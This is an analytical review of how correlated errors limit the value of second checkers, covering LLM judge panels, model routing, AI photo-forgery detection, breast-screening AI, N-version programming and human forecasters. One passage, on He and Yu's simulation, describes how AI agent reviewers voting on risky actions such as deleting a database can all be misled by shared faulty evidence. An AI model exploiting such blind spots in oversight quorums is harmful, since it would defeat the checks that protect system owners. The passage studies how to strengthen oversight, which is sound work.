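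*The One-Word Census* found that newer releases from the six largest providers tended to give more conventional answers in the one-word choices. The trend was much weaker, and no longer statistically clear, when small models were compared only with small ones and large with large. Some of the apparent convergence may therefore come from changes in the sizes of the models that companies release.

One result suggests that the best models are not always the most alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Among most of the models, the deviations had an average correlation of 0.90. The two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other and less than 0.20 with the rest.

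## Does a second checker catch what the first missed?

An insurer that buys two different claims programs still needs to know how many wrong decisions will get past both. Suppose the first checker misses a share $a$ of the wrong decisions, the second misses a share $b$, and their misses have a correlation of $c$. Rearranging Kuncheva and Whitaker's formula gives the share that both miss:

$$ab + c\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

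If each checker misses 10%, the results are:

| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 22% |

A second checker who misses more errors can still be the better choice if their misses overlap less with the first checker's. If the first checker misses 10% of errors, a second who also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, leaves 3.7% undetected. A second who misses 30%, but whose misses are unrelated to the first checker's, leaves 3%.

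This assumes that one flag is enough to get a decision corrected. False alarms also add up. If each checker wrongly flags 5% of correct decisions, the two together flag 9.75% of them when their false alarms are independent and 8.3% when the correlation is 0.3. Checkers that make different errors catch more mistakes together, but they also create more work for whoever reviews the flagged cases.

### Panels of models

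Developers and researchers often have several models judge the same piece of work and take the majority verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information such a panel provides. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

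The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable as the panel's. To derive it, score each judge 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Suppose every judge's score has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of judges has correlation $c$. The sum of $k$ scores has variance $k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)c\sigma^2$, so their average has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(k-1)c]}{k}$$

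The average of $n$ independent scores has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}$$

The average correlation between Kohli's judges was 0.391, so the nine of them were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 independent votes. Five judges would already be worth nearly two. If more judges were added at the same average correlation, the total would approach 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli concludes that no panel of current models can exceed this limit, but that is too strong, because a new judge might be less correlated with the others. Choosing well among these nine hardly helped, however, since the best set of seven was worth 2.22 votes.

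The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. An employer would need marked examples to find out which judge is best, but could use the same examples to check whether it needs a panel.

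Agreement among all nine judges was weaker evidence than it would have been if they had erred independently. They agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong answers.

Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the items on which people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people agreed with the "correct" answer. But the judges' errors were also correlated on clear items. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent votes.

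Kohli's data also include how much people disagreed on each item, which is a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models. Sorting the items into three levels of disagreement explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected if the models' errors were independent. Sorting them into ten levels explained 13.5%. Human disagreement only roughly indicates which items are hard for models, so difficulty could explain a larger share of the gap.

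Simple remedies didn't work. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the options and adding randomness all left the panel at about 2.2 votes. Asking the models to reason before answering reduced it to 1.9. Kohli also tried giving more weight to the more accurate judges, and using a standard method that estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of agreement. Across four sets of questions, neither closed more than 11% of the gap. A third method, which weighted judges by their correlations, closed 21% on one set but did worse than a simple majority on another.

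### When every model is wrong

A company could also use a router, a program that decides which model should answer each question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that routing and voting have the same limit. If a system always returns one of its models' answers, it can't be right when all of them are wrong. Its accuracy is therefore at most one minus the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong.

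The average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine the all-wrong rate. Chen proves this with an example of three models that are each wrong half the time. In both panels below, any two models are wrong together on 25% of questions, as they would be if they were independent, so the correlation between every pair is zero.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| No model wrong | 25% | 0% |
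| One model wrong | 0% | 75% |
| Two models wrong | 75% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 0% | 25% |
| **Highest possible accuracy** | **100%** | **75%** |
| **Majority is right** | **25%** | **75%** |

The last row shows that a high ceiling may be of little use. At least one model in Panel A is right every time, but the others usually outvote it, so the buyer would need a router that could pick the right model each time. Panel B has a lower ceiling, but a simple majority vote reaches it.

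To estimate the all-wrong rate for real models, Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers problems from the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark. Of the 330 problems that every model answered, all 67 models were marked wrong on 17, or 5.2%, with a plausible range of 3.0% to 8.1%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%.

Some of the 17 may be marking errors. Chen reports no check of their answer keys. A program did the marking, and an earlier version misread answers so badly that correcting it raised one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points on a different set of questions. Chen acknowledges that the marks still depend on how the program extracts each answer. Faults in the keys or the marking would be concentrated among these 17, because every model was marked wrong on them. The best model also scored only 83.6%, which is low for a benchmark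 that Chen elsewhere groups with tests that models have nearly mastered. (Chen left out models designed purely for long reasoning, which may be part of the reason.)

If ten of the 17 problems had faulty keys or marking, the all-wrong rate would fall from 5.2% to 2.1%, about the rate predicted from the correlations. The 5.2% figure is therefore best treated as provisional until someone reads those 17 problems.

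In the test on programming problems, Chen guarded against bad marking by keeping only the 63 problems for which the marking program accepted a solution already known to be correct. All 18 models failed on the same five problems, or 7.9%. This is better evidence that all the models sometimes fail on the same problem, but because it rests on only five problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6% to 17.6%.

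The form of the question also makes a large difference. On 130 multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, there was no question that all 52 models got wrong. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models answer in their own words. All 18 failed on 10 of the 79 questions that could be fully marked, or 12.7%. Five language models marked these answers by majority vote. The share of questions that all 18 failed would be 3.8% if one favourable mark were enough, and 24.1% if all five markers had to agree that an answer was right.

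Multiple-choice tests can hide gaps that models share. If 18 models each guess at random among four options, the chance that all of them miss is 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.6%. At least one will almost certainly be marked right, but no router could reliably select that model.

Chen's routers, which choose a model for each question, gained almost nothing even where at least one model had the correct answer. The test used 15 models and questions from four fairly easy benchmarks. The best single model was right on 92.3% of questions, and a perfect router would have reached 96.7%. A simple router trained on the text of the questions captured about 9% of that possible gain, but the uncertainty range included zero. Two more sophisticated routers did worse than always using the best model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, was given each question and a description of every model's strengths, and it sent every question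 to the best model. Chen attributes these results to how little a question's text reveals about which model will be right when the leading ones disagree. Nobody has tested this on the 67-model pool, because Chen hadn't stored the questions needed to train a router there.

Combining models helped when they were about equally good. Chen compared votes among three different models of similar accuracy with votes among three attempts by the best of them. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated attempts, and the mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average. But two weak models can outvote a strong one, however different their errors are. When Chen tried every possible trio from the 15 models, the majority was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on the harder test.

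### Passing doubtful cases to another model

A cascade is cheaper because one model decides the cases it is confident about and passes only the rest to a more expensive model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this on marking, where a judge compares a piece of writing with a list of criteria. They used two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. Three ordinary language models judged the same 5,003 items at 16 to 357 times the cost of the decision models.

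The models mostly made the same mistakes, even though they work so differently. On the errors that Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. A cascade doesn't pass cases to a second model when the first is confident, and these figures suggest that passing them on would have done little good.

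The best cascade was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers used the human marks to choose the confidence threshold for passing cases on. More expensive versions of the language models did no better. The cascades did save a lot of money.

Treating the human marks as correct may overstate how much error the judges share. On six of the seven sets that used graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the raters may have followed unwritten conventions. If so, the judges were applying a different standard, and counting every difference from the human marks as a mistake makes the judges' mistakes look more alike.

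### People and models judging photographs

People seem to be more useful than another model as a check on AI, at least in one legal task. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. They used six image generators to make six fake versions of each photograph, one per generator. Four AI models judged all 1,400 images, and 136 people without forensic training judged 20 each.

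The models and the people failed in different ways. No model called a real photograph fake, but on average the models caught only 44% of the fakes. People caught 65% but wrongly rejected 36% of the real photographs. Across images, the correlation in correctness was 0.66 to 0.84 between two models and 0.26 to 0.34 between a model and people.

Part of the difference in correlation comes from how the researchers measured it. Each image had only two or three human judgements on average, and chance variation in so few judgements lowers their correlation with anything else. The models' correlations are high partly because all four strongly tend to call images real, so they all classify every real photograph correctly and often all misclassify a fake.

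All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes. Tan and colleagues compare this with the 9.9% expected if four average models failed independently. But some generators make much better fakes than others, and this alone would make the models fail together. Multiplying the four models' miss rates for each generator, then averaging over the six generators, gives about 29%. So about two-thirds of the excess comes from differences between generators. This is little help to someone deciding whether a photograph is genuine, because they rarely know which generator a forger would have used.

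One fake showed burnt toast served next to fresh diced tomatoes. All four models classified it as real with high confidence, and GPT-5.1's stated reason was that the textures and lighting looked natural. A participant rejected it because nobody would put burnt food on a plate with good tomatoes. About a fifth of people's written reasons drew on everyday experience like this, compared with almost none of the models'.

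Most people were right and most models were wrong on 18.8% of the images. The reverse was true of another 10.4%, and both groups were wrong on 15.2%. These figures show how much combining people and models could gain, but Tan and colleagues did not test a rule for deciding whom to believe when they disagree. In this test, no model called a real image fake, so it would have been safe to trust any model that called an image fake. The choice is much harder when the models call an image real and a person calls it fake, because people reject so many real photographs.

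### AI in breast screening

The best evidence for pairing people with AI comes from breast screening, where researchers have tested the pairing on real patients. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings.

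The interim results covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard reading, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes later results, in which screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, while radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. More detections aren't always a benefit, since some cancers would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next appointment, are a better test, and the AI group had 12% fewer. This difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was not worse. The share of cancers that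 screening found was significantly higher in the AI group, by 6.7%, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

These results are much more encouraging than the laboratory studies in which wrong AI advice misled radiologists. They are also stronger evidence about what happens to patients, because radiologists were doing their normal work and the results reflected the AI's good advice as well as its bad advice. But the trial doesn't isolate the benefit of the AI and radiologists making different errors. The AI also sent the riskiest mammograms to two readers and helped the radiologists interpret them, so some of the gain could come from better use of radiologists' time.

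*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, which kept the checkers more separate. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its risk score was above a set level, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The study found that this arrangement worked better than conventional reading, though it did not randomly assign the women.

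Interval cancers show more directly whether the AI and radiologists miss different cancers, because radiologists either missed each one or could not see it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the newer of two versions gave its top score to 44.5% of interval cancers and 93.5% of the cancers found by screening.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation between the AI's misses and the radiologists'. The estimate assumes that screening finds 70% of cancers, close to the rate the German programme reported for 2011 to 2016, and counts any AI score below 10 as a miss. The AI then misses about 21% of all cancers, and radiologists and the AI both miss about 17%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 6%, so the correlation is about 0.55. This combines data from different programmes, but it suggests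 that the AI and radiologists tend to miss the same cancers. The AI is still valuable because it gives its top score to almost half of the cancers that radiologists miss.

A radiologist can miss a cancer even when the AI gives the mammogram a high score. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers that followed 3D mammography. The AI marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11. A radiologist who looks at the wrong place and sees healthy tissue may reasonably dismiss the warning.

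Many interval cancers also leave little for a second reader to see. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) reviewed 119 of them from a Swiss programme. Even in retrospect, radiologists saw no sign of cancer on 82 of the mammograms. Software may detect patterns that people can't see, but only another kind of examination can find a cancer that leaves no trace on the image.

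### What makes checkers differ

Kohli's panel confirms that models from different developers can make the same errors. On average, the correlation between two models from the same developer was only 0.05 higher than between two from different developers. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

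Giving the checkers different evidence may do much more. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) considers AI agents that vote on risky changes to computer systems. In one example, an agent proposes deleting a copy of a database. A faulty monitoring tool reports that nobody is using the copy, but the network records and the database's own status page show that people are. Three reviewers who all consult the monitoring tool will probably approve the deletion. If each consults a different source, two of them have good reason to object.

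He and Yu illustrate this with a programmed simulation that involved no real models. They set the probability that a reviewer would be misled by faulty evidence, then counted how often at least two of three simulated reviewers approved an unsafe action:

| Simulated reviewers | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3% |
| Different models, same evidence | 96.8% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% |

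These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and do not measure how real models behave. The "different models" in the simulation differed only in their labels, so using them could hardly have helped. The figures for separate evidence also leave out any weakness that copies of the same model share. He and Yu have written 120 tasks for testing real models, but have not yet run them.

A second program or a supervisor relying on the insurer's faulty flood map would be misled in the same way as the first program. Either could catch the error by looking at a photograph of the street or calling the customer. Sources that look separate can also have a common origin, as when two databases contain copies of the same incorrect record. The insurer therefore needs to know who or what is checking and where each checker's information first came from.

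## How correlated are the errors of human professionals?

Two human assessors at the insurer could get the same claims wrong, even if they never discuss them. They may have passed the same exams and worked from the same handbook, and the company may judge both by how many files they close in a week. Any of these could lead them to the same wrong decision.

### Bias and noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide a group's error into bias and noise. Bias is the average error, which the group shares. Noise is unwanted variation between people who should have given the same answer to the same case.

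Suppose four assessors estimate the cost of repairing a roof, which is really £10,000. Two say £11,000 and two say £13,000. Their average is £12,000, so the bias is £2,000. Each estimate is £1,000 away from that average, so the noise is £1,000. The mean of the squared errors always splits into these two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

With errors measured in thousands of pounds, the squared errors are 1, 1, 9 and 9. Their mean is 5, which is 2² + 1². Averaging many estimates removes the noise but leaves the £2,000 average error, which might come from a price list that all four assessors use.

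A bad price list also makes assessors' errors correlated if it is worse for some roofs than for others. If it overprices slate but not tiles, all the assessors will overestimate the same claims. If it adds £2,000 to every roof, they share a bias that won't show up in the correlation, because adding a constant to everyone's errors doesn't change how they vary together.

*Noise* describes an insurance company where two claims adjusters valuing the same case typically differed by 43%, and two underwriters, who set premiums, by 55%. Most executives expected about 10%. Variation like this makes people's errors less correlated, but only by adding more error, so a low correlation is not always a good sign. For example, assessors who use the same bad price list and also make careless slips will have less correlated errors than careful assessors who use that list, but their estimates will be worse.

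Agreement can also hide a bias. *Noise* recommends that judges form their opinions separately before they discuss them, since discussion can make a group agree without making it right. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports a similar result for teams of small language models that debated rough estimates of quantities. Three rounds of debate cut the spread of answers within a team by 93%, but reduced the error shared by all of a model's answers to a question by only about 1%. People might do better because they may bring different facts to a meeting.

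### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Some of the clearest evidence of shared human error comes from software. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program for the same job, and the computer takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

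Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran a million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

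The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and on average a program failed 702 of the million tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They actually did so on 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

The published counts are also enough to calculate how well a vote would have done. The table gives the average over every group of three programs, where a vote is wrong if at least two of the three fail.

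| | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Vote of three, from the actual results | 37 |
| Vote of three, if failures were independent | 1.1 |

Voting would have cut failures by a factor of 19, compared with more than 600 if the programs had failed independently. The correlation between two programs' failures averaged only about 0.02, but it accounts for nearly all the joint failures.

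About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders relative to the point where the angle is measured. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer's program had several.

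Two programs can contain the same mistake without failing on the same tests. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight tests. The straight-line fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. So we can't predict how often two people's programs will fail together just from knowing that they share a misconception.

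### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation for such results in 1985. They imagined choosing programs at random from all those that competent programmers might write. For a given input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of these programs that would fail. The average of $\theta$ over all inputs, written $E[\theta]$, is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a random input. The chance that two separately chosen programs both fail is

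$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the rate expected if failures are independent. The second is the variance of $\theta$, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, programs will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the people who wrote them have never met. Ruth and a similar colleague would likewise share more mistakes than independence predicts, because both do worse on the awkward claims.

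The model doesn't explain why an input is hard. The problem itself may be difficult, or most programmers may have learned the same bad method. Testing may also catch one person's odd slips more easily than common misconceptions, as Knight and Leveson suggest. If so, good quality control could make errors rarer but the remaining ones more alike.

The experiment used students and a single short problem, so its figures may not apply to large commercial systems. Repeating it for very reliable software would be extremely difficult, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently at the failure rates such software needs. The question of independence matters again because language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper, and *Reliability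 via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with producing many. Versions from a single model may well share more faults than the students' programs did.

### A gorilla in a lung scan

People can also miss the same thing because they have the same instructions. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small lumps that may be cancer. They had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not notice it, although eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

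If a hospital had picked two of these radiologists at random to read the scan, both would have missed the gorilla 69% of the time. They missed about 45% of nodules, which would have suggested a figure of only 20% if the two readers missed things independently.

Missing the gorilla wasn't a medical error, because it isn't a disease and nobody had asked the radiologists to look for it. A single scan also can't show how correlated their errors are. But Lauren Williams and colleagues (2021) later found a similar effect with a medically important abnormality. They gave 50 radiologists a chest scan that showed a 9 cm breast mass. Among those searching for lung nodules, 66% missed it. In a follow-up study, 30 radiologists looked for a wider range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed it.

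The instructions seem to have caused most of those misses. A second radiologist with the same narrow task would often have made the same mistake, but one with a broader task would probably have caught it. The supervisor at the insurer could therefore ask a second assessor a different question about the claim, such as whether anything in the file looks odd, instead of whether the burst-pipe clause applies.

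### A heart treatment that increased deaths

An error can last for years when a whole profession has learned the same reasoning. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them, believing this would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this belief by randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. All 1,498 patients had already taken one of the drugs in a preliminary stage, and it had suppressed their extra beats. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%).

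A doctor could hardly have discovered this from her own patients, because the extra beats went away and the treatment appeared to work. Among 20 such patients, an average of about 1.7 would have died with the drugs and 0.7 without them, and one extra death among people with damaged hearts would not have seemed strange. A colleague giving a second opinion would probably have approved the prescription for the same reasons. The trial revealed the error because it compared deaths in large groups, which neither doctor could do from a patient's file.

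This famous case shows that even near-unanimous agreement among doctors may add little evidence when they all rely on the same argument. Because it is only one case, it can't show how often established treatments are wrong.

### People and models on the same questions

Researchers need to give people and AI systems the same cases to find out whose errors are more correlated. Kohli found that a panel of nine models was worth only about two independent votes, and also estimated the value of a panel of people. Two of the three tests asked how pairs of sentences were related, and the third asked which of two explanations better fitted a short story.

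| Test | Effective votes, ten people | Correlation, people | Effective votes, nine models | Correlation, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 5.8 | 0.08 | 2.2 | 0.39 |
| SNLI | 4.8 | 0.12 | 2.4 | 0.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 4.0 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 0.33 |

For people, Kohli reports only effective votes, so the human correlations in the table are calculated from those figures using the formula for effective votes.

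The comparison favours people because Kohli drew the human panels from the same 100 people whose most common answers were the answer key. If 70 of them fall for a trick in a question's wording, their wrong answer becomes the key, and the test marks all 70 as right. If nine models answer correctly, the test marks them all as wrong and counts this as a shared error.

On the test with two options, no more than half of the people can disagree with the majority on any question, so Eckhardt and Lee's $\theta$ can't exceed 0.5. The correlation between two people's errors then can't exceed 0.5 either, however similar those errors really are, while the limit for models is 1.

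Kohli also simulated the human panels, drawing ten answers at random from the pool for each question. This should give a reasonable average correlation for two people chosen at random, but it can't show whether the correlation is higher between two people with the same training. The people were crowd workers rather than professionals, and any careless answers would have lowered the correlation further.

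Two tests described earlier, Geirhos and colleagues' mixed pictures and the Dutch word puzzles, used answer keys that didn't depend on the people taking part. On both, the error consistency between two people was about 0.33, well above the correlations for people in the table. Two old image-recognition networks shared more errors than people did on the pictures, scoring 0.71 with each other.

### Forecasts and a missing baseline

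A more recent study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), compares people and models at forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A model's error on a question was its estimate minus the outcome, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Spiro compares this with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with some noise.

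The basis for the human range is unclear. Spiro credits it to *The wisdom of select crowds*, a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick about averaging the opinions of a few good judges, but doesn't say which people or questions the range describes. According to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals*, from the Fuqua School of Business, the paper used a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey of professional economists.

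*The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an earlier manuscript by Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), gives an indirect check using the same survey of economists and 40 sets of estimates from laboratory studies. Averaging everyone's answers beat the average individual by 37% in the laboratory studies and by 21% among the economists. If people were equally skilled and their errors were bell-shaped with a correlation of 0.3, the average of a large group should beat the average individual by nearly half. The smaller gains suggest higher correlations, especially among the economists.

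Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, directly measured the correlation between economists' errors in that survey, using forecasts from 1968 to 2023. It was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead the economists were forecasting. At a correlation of 0.80, five economists provide as much information as about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more economists can't raise that figure above 1.25. The range of 0.1 to 0.3 is therefore too low for these professionals, whose errors on growth were at least as correlated as those of Spiro's models.

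These high figures don't show that either economists or models think alike, because everyone's error includes the same outcome. Suppose one forecaster answers 30% to every question and another always answers 60%:

| Outcome | Error of the first | Error of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| No | +0.3 | +0.6 |

The second forecaster's error is always 0.3 higher than the first's, so their errors have a correlation of exactly 1, even though neither forecaster has looked at any of the questions.

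The same thing happens, less perfectly, when forecasts vary. If two people's forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, and both sets have variance $s^2$, the correlation between their errors is

$$\frac{v}{v + s^2}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the outcomes. If half the answers are "yes", $v$ is 0.25. If both people pick their forecasts at random between 0 and 1, $s^2$ is 1/12, and the correlation is 0.75. That is almost the figure Spiro found, from people who have nothing in common.

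The models' forecasts were better than random, so this calculation doesn't show how much of the 0.77 comes from the outcomes. Spiro could reduce the problem by analysing the "yes" and "no" questions separately, since the outcome doesn't vary within each group. Even then, forecasters may agree because they know the same relevant facts. To learn whether models are unusually alike, someone would have to collect individual people's forecasts on the same questions and calculate the correlations in the same way.

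All three models in the study overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared bias than the correlation is. The correlation does not detect this kind of error, because adding the same amount to every estimate leaves it unchanged.

### Do models repeat human biases?

Spiro also examined whether models and people make larger errors on the same topics. For each of five topics, such as health and geopolitics, the study compared the models' average error with the Metaculus crowd's average error on questions settled before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The two sets of five averages had a correlation of 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data.

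Five topics are far too few to support that conclusion. Much of the correlation comes from technology, where both the models and the crowd overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 percentage points. Without technology, the correlation falls to 0.55. The crowd's figure for technology is based on only 16 questions. Because both groups were judged against the same outcomes, both would look overconfident about technology if unusually few of those 16 events happened. For questions settled after ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28, but that figure is just as unreliable.

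Models may learn mistakes from what people write. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that their training data may also include forecasts from prediction websites. A model could then match the crowd's errors by repeating its forecasts, without having learned any general human bias.

Models could also influence human forecasters, if forecasters now consult them. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but this could be because they moved towards the eventual outcomes. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out an influence.

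## What happens when many institutions make the same error about one person?

People can often recover from one professional's mistake by going to another. If an employer wrongly rejects a good applicant, she can apply to another, whose recruiter may value different things or read her CV more carefully. Under *algorithmic monoculture*, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones, the next employer may repeat the first one's mistake.

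Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants. If they err independently, all five will reject about one suitable applicant in 3,000. If they all use the same program, all five will reject one in five. The number of wrong rejections is the same either way, but with the shared program the same people receive all of them.

### A better program can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared program can harm the employers too. In the paper's basic model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both firms. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

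In one example, an algorithm ranks candidate A first and C second, while Firm 1's own ranking puts B first. If only Firm 2 uses the algorithm, it hires A and Firm 1 hires B. If both firms use it, they hire A and C, and Firm 1's preference for B has no effect.

Both firms can end up worse off this way. To put numbers on it, take three candidates and assume that each firm cares only about getting the best one. A firm's own ranking puts her first 57% of the time, and the algorithm's does so 60% of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her, calculated from one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. (In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for the firms and 0.46 for the algorithm.)

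| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own ranking** | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 46.0% | 43.7% |

Each firm is more likely to hire the best candidate if it uses the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both firms use it, and each has a 43.7% chance of hiring that candidate, compared with 44.2% if neither used it. The chance that either of them hires the best candidate falls from 88.4% to 87.3%.

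The firm that hires second bears the loss. When both firms use the same algorithm, the first takes the top-ranked candidate and the second gets the runner-up. When they rank candidates separately, the second firm often still gets its own favourite, who may be someone the first firm underrated.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, some algorithm will have this effect however accurate the firms' own rankings are. But the effect occurs only if the algorithm is just slightly better than the firms. In the example above, both firms would gain from sharing it if it put the best candidate first more than about 62% of the time. The losses in the paper's examples are also small. In one, with three firms, the average quality of hires falls from 0.552 to 0.551, and in another the loss is about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture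 does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it studies. Still, a firm would have trouble noticing the loss, because its own tests would correctly show that the algorithm beats its recruiters.

### People whom every system fails

The average quality of the people hired says little about anyone the firms wrongly reject. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured how often several systems all fail the same person, compared with how often this would happen by chance. If two systems fail shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of people, and both fail a share $b$, the measure is

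$$\frac{b}{f_1 f_2}$$

A value of 1 means the systems fail the same people only as often as they would by chance. If each system fails 10% of people and both fail the same 3%, the value is 3.

The researchers trained simple models on data that included American census records and German loan records. Models trained on the same people generally shared more failures than models trained on separate samples, even where their error rates were almost identical. Building on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects. In a test on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch shared more failures than models built on the same pretrained model. In the census data, the effect of sharing training data was clear for individuals but barely visible in averages for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss the people whom every system fails.

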